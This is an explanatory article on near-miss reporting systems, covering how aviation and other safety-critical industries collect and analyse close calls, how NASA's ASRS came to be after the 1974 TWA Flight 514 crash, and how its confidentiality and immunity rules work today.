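# Near-miss reporting systems: how aviation and the electric grid run them, what makes them work, and whether they suit AI failures

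## What near-miss reports are and why safety organisations collect them

A near-miss reporting system collects accounts of events that nearly caused harm and uses them to warn others who face the same risk. Pilots, nurses, train drivers or plant operators describe what happened, usually in their own words, and analysts look for the cause. Such systems exist in aviation, shipping, health care, nuclear power, construction, oil and gas, railways and the armed forces. The best known is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for American civil aviation. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the electric grid, publishes short accounts of power-system trouble for a similar purpose. More recently, writers on AI policy have asked whether AI developers need a similar system.

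Organisations collect near-miss reports because of two beliefs, which *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (2025) sets out for hospitals. The first is that many near misses usually precede a harmful event and have the same causes. The second is that people who were present can describe conditions that nobody else saw and that they themselves will soon forget. Hardly anyone disputes the value of witnesses, but people have long disagreed about whether near misses and disasters share causes. The answer affects what an organisation can expect to learn from the reports.

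### Hazard, near miss, incident, accident

The eCFR, the online edition of the US federal regulations, defines "accident" and "incident" for aviation in *§ 830.2 Definitions*, but not "near miss" or "hazard". An accident involves a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and happens between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has left the aircraft. An incident is any other occurrence in the aircraft's operation that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". The usual working definition of a near miss comes from safety research. *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (Barach and Small, 2000) describes an event that could have had bad consequences but did not, and was "indistinguishable from fully fledged adverse events in all but outcome".

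Suppose the painted line where aircraft must stop before entering a runway has worn away. The worn paint is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm, even when no aircraft is nearby. One wet night, a crew misses the line and taxis onto the runway while another aircraft is seconds from landing. The arriving pilot sees them and climbs away. This event is a near miss. It is also an incident under the federal definition, which includes anything that could have affected safety.

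Suppose instead that the arriving pilot lands, brakes hard and swerves clear, bursting two tyres, and a flight attendant breaks a finger. Harm has now occurred, but the event is still an incident rather than an accident, because the regulations exclude tyres and brakes from "substantial damage" and simple finger fractures from "serious injury". It would be an accident if one aircraft had torn open the other's fuselage or if anyone had died, even though the paint, the rain and the taxiing crew's mistake are the same in every version.

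Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine American safety-critical industries for lessons about general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as large language models. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, they add a stage between hazard and near miss, which they call a "situation". A hazard becomes a situation once something comes within its reach, as when the crew taxies towards the missing line.

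Beyond this, usage varies, and Barach and Small found no fixed vocabulary across the systems they compared. In hospitals, *Fix and forget or fix and report* (2015) separates an ambiguous prescription that staff catch before it reaches the patient from an event that reaches the patient but happens to do no harm. The sociologist Michal Tamuz, whom Barach and Small cite, holds that broad and ambiguous definitions help because people then report dangers nobody has listed yet. Wei and Heim warn that vague thresholds hamper learning and let companies avoid reporting. Both views can be right, because broad definitions encourage pilots to report voluntarily, while companies with a legal duty to report need thresholds precise enough that they can't argue an event falls outside them.

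### The reporting cycle

The cycle starts when someone notices a near miss. On the runway, that could be the taxiing captain, the arriving pilot or the controller in the tower. A great many near misses are noticed but never reported. The hospital staff in *Fix and forget or fix and report* nearly always fixed the problem and moved on, which helped that patient but left the cause in place for the next one. Harvey and Cregan (2023), in *Shared Lessons about Near Miss Reporting Across Industries*, describe research in shipping in which fewer than 40 percent of participants reported the near misses they encountered. In a study of nurses, 80 percent said they intended to report near misses, but more than half had reported none in the past year.

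If the captain does report, she writes down what she saw and did, and an analyst calls her back to clarify details, such as whether there was a sign beside the taxiway and whether its lights were on. The analyst then de-identifies the report by removing her name, the flight number, the date and anything else that would show who was involved. This can also remove useful information. For example, nobody can repaint a line without knowing which airport it is at, so the alert to the airport's operator has to include the location, even if the version that everyone else reads leaves it out.

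Analysis means comparing the report with earlier ones and asking what made the mistake easy. It should also cover what prevented the collision, in this case a pilot watching the runway in the rain. Designers of reporting forms tend to forget this. Harvey and Cregan cite a review of 22 near-miss systems, none of which had a section for what kept the event from becoming an accident.

A warning can reach other crews within days, well before anyone has repainted the line. Repainting is a weak fix because the paint wears away again. Lights set into the pavement at the stopping point cost more, but they are a stronger fix because they don't depend on paint. The last step is to check some months later whether crews still roll past. Companies that handle their own reports follow a slightly different order. The version that Harvey and Cregan draw from the literature includes an early step for deciding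 how much effort each report deserves, and has no step for removing names.

### The choices every system makes

Anyone who sets up a near-miss reporting system has to decide whether reporting is mandatory, who may know reporters' names, who receives the reports, and what happens to people who admit a mistake.

Legal duties to report mostly cover serious harm. In the industries that Wei and Heim examined, hospitals must tell state agencies about severe incidents and airlines must report certain accidents and collisions. A death is easy to define and hard to conceal, but a near miss may be known only to the people involved. This makes a duty to report near misses difficult to enforce, and Barach and Small conclude that all reporting is to some extent voluntary. Organisations may also interpret reporting duties narrowly. Wei and Heim cite research on American data-breach laws, some of which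 exempted encrypted data. Companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

Reports can be anonymous, meaning that even the body receiving them doesn't know who wrote them, or confidential, meaning that the body knows but promises not to reveal the name. Of the 12 systems that Barach and Small compared, ten were confidential and two were anonymous. The main reason to prefer confidentiality is that analysts can phone the reporter to clarify details. Anonymous reports may also be less reliable, and in some settings nobody can guarantee anonymity. Barach and Small still see a case for anonymity in a system's early years, until staff trust the people running it and have seen some results.

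The recipient may be a regulator, an industry body or a neutral third party. A regulator can order repairs, but it can also fine the person who reports. Wei and Heim found that regulators usually oversee compulsory reporting, while agencies without the power to punish may find it easier to win trust. They add that a regulator may not want many reports, since these can reflect badly on its own oversight. An industry body knows the equipment and the people, but it depends on the firms whose failures it describes. A neutral third party, such as NASA in the case of ASRS, does not employ, compete with or punish those who report, but it has to persuade someone else to carry out the fix. Wei and Heim observe that systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold its members to account, because the two aims require opposite choices on nearly all of these points.

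To address the remaining concern, punishment, some systems offer limited immunity, a promise to waive certain penalties for a person who reports under stated conditions. The promise is usually based on what safety specialists call just culture, the idea that people should be punished for reckless or deliberate acts but not for honest mistakes. Under such a rule, the captain who missed a worn line in the rain would not be punished, but a captain who saw the line and crossed it without permission to save five minutes could be, even if he filed a report.

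A just culture is therefore narrower than a "no-blame" culture, although the two overlap in practice. Harvey and Cregan describe companies that don't discipline staff for near misses but still punish breaches of a few cardinal rules, even when the offender reports them. They advise such companies to publish these exceptions in advance, because one unexpected punishment can badly damage trust in the whole arrangement. Barach and Small note that reporting in aviation fell noticeably when trust between the parties broke down.

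### Why collect events that hurt nobody

Safe industries have few accidents to study. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) points out that the better aviation becomes at preventing accidents and serious incidents, the less it has to learn from, if it learns mainly from things that went wrong. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn when they have too few past events to study. They can study each rare event in far more depth, or collect reports of accidents that almost happened.

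Near misses far outnumber adverse events, though nobody knows by exactly how much. Barach and Small give a range of 3 to 300 near misses for every adverse event, and the Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) gives a figure of up to 7 to 100 times as many. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18 percent did minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. A range as wide as 3 to 300 reflects differences in definition as much as differences in danger. Counting every wrongly set switch gives a bigger number than counting only aircraft that passed within a wingspan of each other.

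Witnesses can also often tell investigators more after a near miss than after an accident. The people who knew most may die in a fatal collision, and survivors may be reluctant to talk for legal reasons. After the near miss on the runway, both crews are alive, nobody is suing, and the captain can say what she thought she was looking at. Barach and Small add that investigators can study how people recovered from the error, and that hindsight distorts accounts less when the outcome wasn't terrible.

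Hindsight can make near misses look like clearer warnings than they were. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from the American Industrial Hygiene Association (AIHA), takes the case of a tank that explodes after several near misses. The earlier events now look like warnings, but if tanks had no more near misses than other parts of the plant, managers had no particular reason to single them out. To know whether near misses of some type predict accidents, an analyst also has to look at all the ones that led to nothing. Investigators who start from an accident and work backwards seldom do this.

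### Heinrich's ratio and its critics

The belief that small events foretell large ones is associated with a ratio estimated by H. W. Heinrich, who worked in the engineering and inspection division of the Travelers Insurance Company. He complained there that insurers' accident codes listed machines and not causes. In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, he insisted on separating the cause (an unsafe practice) from the accident (the worker collides with something) and the injury (a broken arm). This distinction allows for accidents without injury, which one can then try to count. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Heinrich estimated that of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Safety trainers have drawn this 1:29:300 ratio as a triangle ever since.

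Heinrich's ratio is poorly supported. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) compares the four editions of his book. The first, in 1931, says the 330 accidents "all have the same cause". The second instead describes accidents "of the same kind", and the third adds that they involve the same person. Heinrich gave no new data for any of these changes. The fourth edition, in 1959, mentions a study of over 5,000 cases. By Heinrich's own ratio, more than 4,500 of those would have been accidents without injury, which hardly any company kept files on in the 1920s. The original records have not been found. The "1" in the ratio stands for a major injury, not a death as many people suppose. Heinrich counted any injury reported to an insurer or a compensation commissioner as major, and a scratch or bruise that needed first aid as minor.

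Later studies produced other ratios, which vary too much for any one to be universal. According to *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014), Bird and Germain (1969) found 10 minor injuries and 600 events without injury for each major injury, while Fletcher (1972) found 19 and 175. British figures for single industries vary even more. For each reportable injury, food manufacturing had 48 events without injury and construction had 3,569.

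Manuele raises the more serious objection that many fatal accidents are one-off events whose causes have little in common with those of the cuts and stumbles that fill the records. A building worker who steps backwards through an unguarded opening on the tenth floor does not have ten chances in eleven of walking away unhurt, as the ratio would imply. Manuele also points to American insurance figures for 1999 to 2003, in which claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. The refinery's injury statistics, which mostly recorded slips and trips, had looked good even though one tower had released flammable vapour six times in ten years, as Andrew Hopkins recounts in Risk & Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010).

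The best test so far partly supports both sides. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether a mine's lesser events in one year predicted a death there in the next. Each additional reportable event without injury raised the odds of a death by 8 percent. But big mines have more events of every kind, and the increase fell to 2 percent after Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and the other types of event. After the same adjustments, each additional permanently disabling injury raised the odds by 37 percent, while ordinary injuries, with or without lost days, no longer predicted deaths. The triangle was clearer when they graded injuries by the number of days lost, so its shape depends partly on how one defines severity. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a follow-up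 on the same federal data, again found that lesser incidents can predict deaths, with caveats.

The events without injury that mines must report include roof falls, gas ignitions, fires that burn for more than half an hour and miners trapped for as long, all of which can kill miners. Yorio and Moore describe mixed evidence on whether minor and major accidents generally share causes. But near-miss reporting doesn't require that general claim or the ratio to hold, only that particular near misses develop in the same way as particular disasters, as the two aircraft on the wet runway did until the last few seconds.

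### What a rising count can mean

Rebbitt mentions a finding about American construction that looks absurd at first: where recorded injuries were low, deaths tended to be high. One explanation is that low-injury records came from places where people did not report injuries, while a death is hard to leave out. The same trouble affects every count of near misses, and a line of arithmetic shows why:

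reports received = events that occurred × share reported

Only the left-hand side is visible. Suppose that an airline received 20 near-miss reports last year and 40 this year. Each of the following histories fits:

| | Events | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| This year, if flying became more dangerous | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| This year, if crews became more candid | 100 | 40% | 40 |
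| This year, if flying became safer and crews much more candid | 50 | 80% | 40 |

A fall in the number of reports is no easier to interpret. Ten reports could mean 50 events if crews still report 20 percent of them, or 200 events if crews now report only 5 percent. The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share reported, so reports could double because events doubled, because the share doubled, or because both changed.

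To separate them, an analyst needs an outside measure of what really happened, which is sometimes available. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife which estimated that 91 percent reached the federal reporting systems. Bird strikes often dent the aircraft, but most near misses leave no physical evidence. Even for events that injure patients, Barach and Small give estimates that between 50 and 96 percent go unreported. At those rates, 20 reports could represent anywhere from 40 to 500 events.

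The share of events that people report also varies by kind of event. People are less willing to report events that embarrass them, and Wei and Heim note that removing confidentiality can change which kinds of events people report, as well as how many. A system may therefore receive many reports about faulty equipment and very few about tired pilots, even if faulty equipment is not the greater danger.

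Individual reports are still useful despite this. One captain's report of a missing line is enough to get it repainted, however many of her colleagues kept quiet. But problems arise when an organisation treats the total as a score, because a manager whose bonus depends on a low count can get one either by removing hazards or by making people regret reporting.

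## Why aviation reports went to NASA instead of the regulator, 1968–1976

The US Navy was collecting anonymous near-miss reports almost thirty years before NASA began collecting confidential ones. In 1947 Lieutenant Commander Trygve Holl, the safety officer of a Navy squadron, came up with a form on which airmen could describe a close call without signing their names. The Navy called it the Anymouse, a pun on "anonymous", and by September 1955 airmen had sent in more than 400. One described a small flash explosion inside an oxygen mask. The same thing had happened before, and people had blamed poor maintenance. This time an officer pressed for a thorough investigation, which found that a contractor had altered the cockpit microphone socket, which let the plug go in the wrong way.

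Although the Navy could discipline the people whose Anymouse reports it read, anonymity protected them, and the Navy also promised not to treat the reports as confessions. Approach (1961), the Navy's aviation safety magazine, carried a notice that Anymouse reports "may not be construed as incriminating" under military law. The Naval Safety Command still runs the scheme, and its current instructions also let people sign a report and ask that their names stay private.

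### The FAA offers immunity, 1968–1971

Civil pilots answer to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the rules of flying and can fine pilots or suspend their certificates. In 1959 it began inviting them to report near midair collisions, in which two aircraft in flight almost hit each other. Many pilots kept quiet or left out important details. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), a circular announcing a one-year study, acknowledged that pilots feared punishment for any rule they had broken.

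The circular offered generous immunity. Once somebody reported a near midair collision, the FAA would take no action against anyone involved, including the other pilot and the controller, even if the report or a later investigation revealed a violation. There was no exception for recklessness. Reporters' names were much less protected. The form asked for the reporter's name, address and flying hours. The FAA always knew who had written, and it would keep these details from the public only if the reporter objected in writing.

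The resulting report, the FAA's *Near midair collision report of 1968* (1969), found that most of the hazardous near misses occurred in crowded airspace around large airports with air traffic control, where aircraft under a controller's direction mixed with others flown by sight, according to the agency's official chronology, quoted in Brown's *FAA History Lesson* (2007). Two weeks later the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, published its own study of the 38 midair collisions of 1968. Most of these happened in uncrowded airspace at or near airports without air traffic control, and all 71 people who died were in private or other non-airline aircraft.

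The mismatch may have arisen because pilots can report only the aircraft they see, and only the larger airports have controllers to point them out. Near misses and collisions may also actually have happened in different places. Either way, the reports were a poor guide to where aircraft were most likely to collide. They could still be a good guide to dangers for airliners, which seldom collided with anything but carried far more people.

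The FAA extended the immunity to the end of 1971 because it wanted to measure the effect of changes it had made since the study, as it explained in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969). It then ended the policy because later reports had confirmed the 1969 findings. The Civil Aeronautics Board had dropped an earlier voluntary programme for much the same reason, after three years of reports that showed little change. Stopping once the pattern is clear makes sense for a survey, but less so for a warning system, because next month's hazard may be new. The immunity had also covered only near midair collisions, so it gave no protection to a crew that had nearly flown into a mountain.

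The FAA kept asking for reports after the immunity ended, but comparing reports from before and after is an imperfect test of how much the immunity mattered, because other conditions changed too. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) cancelled the postage-free reporting form on the same day as the immunity. It also asked for the pilot's name without repeating the offer to keep it from the public, though it promised that any response would be "of a positive rather than disciplinary nature". If fewer pilots reported after that, the reason could have been the loss of the immunity, the privacy or the form.

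### TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 left Columbus, Ohio, for Washington National Airport with 92 people aboard. During the flight, a controller told the crew that strong crosswinds had stopped landings at National, so they diverted to Dulles, the other Washington airport. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) describes what happened next.

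Controllers brought the flight down in stages to 7,000 feet and put it on a course towards Dulles that did not appear on the pilots' charts. When the aircraft was still 44 miles out, the Dulles controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12 without mentioning an altitude. The crew understood the clearance as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, the minimum for the last part of the approach.

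Their chart showed the approach twice, once from above and once from the side. The side view showed the 1,800 feet but not the higher minimum altitudes farther from the airport, which appeared only on the view from above. The captain remarked that a higher minimum applied as far as Round Hill, a navigation point on the way in. The crew briefly discussed it, but he decided that the clearance allowed them to go down to the approach altitude anyway.

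The aircraft descended through cloud and heavy turbulence to about 1,750 feet. A horn warned that the ground was close, and the captain called for power. At 11:10 the aircraft hit the western slope of Mount Weather, Virginia, about 25 nautical miles from Dulles, killing everyone on board. The controller, whose radar map showed neither Round Hill nor the high ground, asked for the flight's altitude and got no reply.

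Pilots and controllers had come to understand the word "cleared" differently. Controllers often guided aircraft below the minimums on the pilots' charts, using a separate set of safe altitudes that pilots could not see. Pilots were used to this help and tended to assume that a controller who gave no altitude limit had checked the ground below. FAA witnesses told the inquiry that the crew had been navigating for themselves and so were responsible for keeping clear of the ground. But until May 1970 the FAA's manual for pilots had told them to start descending to the "approach" altitude as soon as possible after receiving a clearance. The agency deleted this sentence without marking the change on the page, and some pilots never noticed. According to the magazine Reason, several pilots, including the head of the Air Force's instrument flight centre, testified that they would also have descended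 to 1,800 feet.

The NTSB named the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause and blamed unclear procedures for that decision. It added that the captain should have recognized the danger from the overhead view on the approach chart.

### Who already knew

Six weeks before the crash, a United Airlines crew misunderstood the same clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to Connell (2017) in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. AVweb's *ASRS* adds that this happened at night and that the crew told United, which sent a caution to all its pilots. The caution did not reach other airlines because they had no channel for passing such notices to one another.

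Accounts differ on whether the FAA knew. AVweb mentions only the company, and Reason says the FAA had no procedure for receiving such reports. Linda Connell, a former director of ASRS, says in the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Safety through confidentiality* that the FAA did hear about it but "didn't know what to do with the information". Connell ran the programme that this story is usually told to justify, so her version would be stronger with a second source. Nobody suggests that the warning reached TWA's pilots.

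TWA had known about the general problem for more than four years before Flight 514 crashed, although the usual account is that another airline knew and TWA didn't. The NTSB found that on July 1, 1970, TWA wrote to the FAA about approach clearances that gave no altitude, and called the situation potentially disastrous. The Air Force had raised similar questions in 1967. In December 1970 the FAA sent controllers a notice telling them to guard against the misunderstanding, then cancelled it the following June. The controllers' manual had a similar rule in 1974, but the FAA maintained that it didn't apply to Flight 514. The NTSB listed the agency's failure to act in time as a contributing factor.

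A reporting system would therefore not have revealed a new hazard to the FAA, but it might still have helped. TWA's letter dealt with the wording of clearances in general, while the United crew could name the runway, the chart and the mountain. A crew bound for Dulles would have found a one-page alert with those details hard to ignore.

### A programme that pilots would not use

The accident strengthened the case for an existing idea, a programme for reporting incidents. A task force of senior pilots, set up by Transportation Secretary Claude Brinegar, recommended such a programme and concluded that it would need to protect reporters' identities and perhaps give them immunity (Eisenbraun, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, 1980). The NTSB also recommended one, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997).

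In April 1975 James Dow, the FAA's acting administrator, announced the Aviation Safety Reporting Program. It covered any unsafe condition and gave immunity to pilots and controllers who reported in time, except for accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Hardly anyone used it. Connell says it received no reports in six months, while Eisenbraun writes only that it ran "without result" and that the flow of information was light.

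Reports went to NASA partly because pilots feared punishment. They saw little sense in admitting mistakes to the FAA, which policed them, whatever it promised. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union, wanted someone outside the FAA to process the reports and keep the pilots' names confidential.

Pilots also had a grievance about the 1968 study. The FAA had formally kept its promise of immunity, but they believed it had mishandled what they told it. Eisenbraun reports a common view among participants that the agency had not shared the data and had manipulated or omitted some of it. These are the participants' claims, but the FAA did undercount near-midair reports in the 1980s. *Aviation Safety* (Moore 1987), a report for Congress, describes how the agency, after dismissing most of its controllers in 1981, often cited a falling number of these reports as evidence that flying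 was still safe. A consumer group obtained the raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that many had never entered the database. Reports had been rising, and the FAA then raised its figures from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984.

Moore attributes the missing reports to office procedure. Staff logged a report only after an inspector had investigated it, and some reports never reached headquarters. But the FAA also ran air traffic control, so a low count of near misses made its own work look good.

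### Choosing NASA and bargaining over immunity

NASA had no power to fine or ground pilots, and it already had a group studying human error in aviation at its Ames Research Center in California. The group included the physician Charles Billings, and Connell recalls that it had begun work on a reporting system modelled on the Anymouse. An FAA circular reprinted in *aviation safety report system* (2010) dates the FAA's agreement with NASA to August 15, 1975. NASA would receive and analyse the reports as what Eisenbraun calls an "honest broker", although the FAA paid part of the cost.

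The FAA then had to win over the organisations whose members would do the reporting. It approached the pilots' union, the controllers' union, the associations of private and business flyers, and a consumer group. They agreed to recommend the system after it was changed to keep airline names and the make and model of aircraft out of the database. Leaving out the make and model made the data less useful, since a badly placed switch in one type of cockpit is hard to find in records that omit the type. Industry representatives also sat on an advisory committee from the start, which the FAA's *NASA Reporting* counts as a major factor in the system's success.

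Dow insisted on strong immunity and, by Connell's account, had to fight a "significant bureaucratic battle" over it. Under the terms of April 1976, a person had five days to send NASA a report or written notice that one was coming. The FAA had 45 days from the incident to ask NASA whether anyone had reported it. If someone had, the FAA waived discipline for everyone involved. Pilots and controllers could therefore report each other's mistakes without getting each other into trouble. The waiver did not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passed on those reports with the names attached. The FAA could still act against recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct using evidence it had found itself, but not the report.

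NASA received 1,464 reports in the program's first three months, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976). In that time, NASA sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards and received replies to 108. In 70 cases, the recipient was doing something about the problem. NASA could not order anyone to act, so the weakness that TWA's 1970 letter had exposed remained, but warnings about a hazard now reached more than one office.

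### How much of this was due to NASA

Reports rose from almost none in 1975 to 1,464 in one quarter of 1976, but the change of recipient may not explain the whole increase, because it was not the only thing that changed.

| | 1968 study | 1975 programme | ASRS, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | FAA | FAA | NASA |
| Subject | Near midair collisions | Any unsafe condition | Any unsafe condition |
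| Who got immunity | Everyone involved | The person who reported | Everyone involved |
| Exceptions | None listed | Accidents, crimes, recklessness and similar | Much the same as in 1975 |
| Aviation organisations | Their members took part | Most opposed it | Recommended it |

The 1968 study suggests that pilots will report to a regulator if it offers broad immunity and they have not yet had a bad experience with it. By 1975 they had had one, and the same agency's promise of immunity was not enough. In 1976 they got a new recipient for their reports, wider immunity and the support of their own organisations, all at once. NASA's involvement may have mattered mainly because it persuaded the unions, which then persuaded the pilots. The TWA crash alone can't explain the difference between 1975 and 1976, since memories of it were fresher in 1975.

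A dispute in 1979 separates the factors a little better. Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, proposed abolishing the immunity and leaving NASA's role unchanged. He had a reasonable argument, since over 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and the immunity had prevented another 116. The president of the pilots' union replied that nobody would report in detail if the FAA could then build a case against them. Eisenbraun points out that this was partly a misunderstanding, because the FAA would still not have seen the reports.

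The two sides compromised. Immunity now covered only the person who filed the report, and only if the FAA had not previously found that person in violation. NASA still held the names, and a new federal regulation barred the FAA from using the reports for discipline, except for information about crimes and accidents. By 1997 ASRS was receiving about 32,000 reports a year, several times as many as in the 1970s. Air traffic had also grown, but hardly by enough to explain the increase. Pilots evidently didn't need immunity for everyone involved, so long as the FAA could not see who had filed the report. We still don't know whether they would report to NASA with no immunity at all, because Bond never got to try removing it.

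## How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works, 1976 to today

A private pilot was flying alone up the California coast in a small single-engine aircraft and wanted to cross the controlled airspace around Monterey. Pilots may enter this kind of airspace, known as Class C, only after making radio contact with a controller. The pilot called at least four times and heard the controller answering other aircraft, but got no reply. Monterey's airspace has an outer ring that starts at 1,500 feet and a core that reaches the ground, so the pilot descended to 1,300 feet to pass under the ring. The aircraft carried no lifesaving equipment for a water landing, so near Pacific Grove the pilot turned east to stay close to land, and flew into the core. The pilot noticed, turned around and left after about a minute inside.

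A pilot reported an incursion to ASRS even though no controller had called about it. The account appeared in *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an issue of CALLBACK, NASA's monthly safety bulletin. The incursion harmed nobody, but it broke a rule, so the pilot risked a penalty from the FAA.

### From the form to the public database

The report form takes about half an hour to fill in. In *Why Should I Participate?*, Koteskey explains to private pilots that controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators each have their own version, while pilots use a general one with three parts. The identification strip at the top asks for the reporter's name, address and telephone numbers and the date of the event. The middle has boxes for the pilot's experience, the weather, the airspace and the equipment, including the type of aircraft, with instructions to leave out the registration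 and flight number. The bottom has space to describe what happened.

The Monterey pilot gave three causes: losing track of the airspace while hand-flying low over water, choosing to go under the ring instead of climbing over the whole area, and getting no answer on the radio. The pilot also wrote that radio reception south of Carmel has been poor for years and suggested putting a relay on a ridge there. A radar record of the flight would have shown the half-mile incursion but not its causes or the reception problem.

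Analysts who have worked as pilots, controllers or mechanics read each report within five working days. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* (March 2024) says two analysts read every report, but Koteskey and CALLBACK's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) mention only one. NASA may have dropped the second reading as the number of reports grew, or these two sources may just describe the same procedure more simply.

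The readers look for hazards that someone should be told about immediately. They also pick out accounts of accidents and crimes, which the system does not protect, and decide which reports deserve a full analysis. If several people report the same event, the analysts combine their accounts into one record. If the Monterey controller had also written in, the record might have included the reason nobody answered.

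An analyst may then telephone the reporter to ask, in this case, where exactly the radio stopped working. The analyst has to call before NASA mails the identification strip back to the reporter, stamped with the date the report arrived. The report, confidential until then, becomes anonymous, because NASA keeps no copy of the strip and can no longer find out who wrote it. This protects the reporter even if someone later demands the files, but it also means that analysts can't go back to the pilot with further questions.

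De-identification involves more than removing the name. Becky Hooey, who directs ASRS, writes in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (2021) that analysts do it case by case and need experience of flying or air traffic control, since an unusual route or aircraft can also identify a person. The same issue of CALLBACK has a report from a government pilot who came within about 500 feet of a Boeing 747, in which the analysts replaced the airport names with "ZZZ". In the Monterey report they left every place name in. CALLBACK doesn't explain the difference, but a complaint about a gap in radio coverage is useless without the location. The other pilot's main lesson, about a controller who handed over an aircraft without mentioning nearby traffic, applies anywhere.

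An analyst then codes the report, labelling it with terms from a fixed list so that people can search for it. After the coding is checked, the report enters the public database and NASA destroys the original. Anyone can read the database entry, which includes the reporter's own words. Until 1995, the FAA notes, the database left out the make and model of the aircraft, as aviation organisations had requested in 1975.

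Analysts read every report at least once, but fewer than 20 percent enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA keeps basic facts from the rest, such as the month, place, aircraft type and kind of event. The Flight Safety Foundation found that these basic records leave out the narrative, and that analysts choose subjectively which reports to process in full. Charles Billings, who helped design the system, thought its value lay in careful study of the narratives, not in counting events. What analysts learn from the narratives of reports that aren't fully processed therefore depends largely on the first reading.

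Connell lists five kinds of event that analysts must always code in full: near midair collisions, aircraft under control but heading for the ground, critical equipment problems, critical conflicts on the ground, and loss of control. FAA offices can also ask for complete coverage of a subject. By 2021, analysts were fully processing every report about drones, hazardous materials and Covid-19.

### What the pilot gets in return

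The FAA makes two separate promises to people who report. One is a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, which forbids the FAA to use an ASRS report, or any information derived from it, in an enforcement action unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

This regulation would not stop the FAA from punishing the Monterey pilot on other evidence. The aircraft was broadcasting its position the whole time, so the FAA could prove the incursion without ever seeing the report. The other promise, a waiver of penalties, deals with this case. It appears in the current advisory circular, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA may still find that the pilot committed a violation, but it will impose neither a fine nor a suspension if all of these conditions hold:

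- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in an earlier enforcement action during the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when they learned of it or should have learned of it.

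The strip that NASA mails back is the pilot's proof of having filed a report. NASA keeps no copy, so the FAA learns that a pilot has reported only if the pilot chooses to show the strip. In 1976, the FAA instead asked NASA whether anyone had reported an incident.

The FAA added the wording about when the pilot learned of the violation to the circular in 2011. According to AOPA, the association of private pilots and aircraft owners, pilots before then often first heard of a problem when an inspector telephoned several weeks after the flight, when the 10-day deadline had already passed. Many FAA officials gave these pilots the waiver anyway, but they didn't have to.

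The waiver cancels only the penalty. If the FAA finds that the Monterey pilot committed a violation, the finding goes on the pilot's record, and the pilot can't get another waiver for the next five years, however promptly they report. Filing a report doesn't use up the protection, so a pilot whose mistakes never come to the FAA's attention can file as many as they like. The circular mentions fines and suspensions, but not revocation (the outright loss of a certificate) or what an employer may do.

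The table applies both promises to variations on the Monterey flight.

| What the pilot did | Can the FAA use the report? | Does the FAA waive the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Strayed in by mistake, reported within 10 days | No | Yes |
| The same, but with a violation on record from three years ago | No | No |
| Strayed in by mistake, knew it at once, reported after three weeks | No | No |
| Got no answer and flew through on purpose | No | No |
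| Hit another aircraft, causing an accident | Yes | No |
| Was smuggling drugs | Yes | No |

A pilot who breaks a rule deliberately loses the waiver of penalties, but the FAA still can't use the report as evidence. Even deliberate violators can therefore report a hazard without adding to the case against them.

In the last two rows, the pilot would have been better off not writing to NASA. NASA sends accounts of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, and accounts of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached. The form warns of this in capital letters.

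Controllers who have a reporting programme of their own get their protection from its terms instead of this waiver.

### Who pays, who holds the reports and who reads them

The FAA pays for most of ASRS and grants the immunity, while NASA runs the system and holds the reports. Employees of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton read the reports at its offices in Sunnyvale, California. The firm says it has worked on ASRS since 2004 (Booz Allen Hamilton, 2016). In 2024 NASA awarded it a new contract worth up to $38.4 million, which can run until April 2029 and also covers a similar system for railways.

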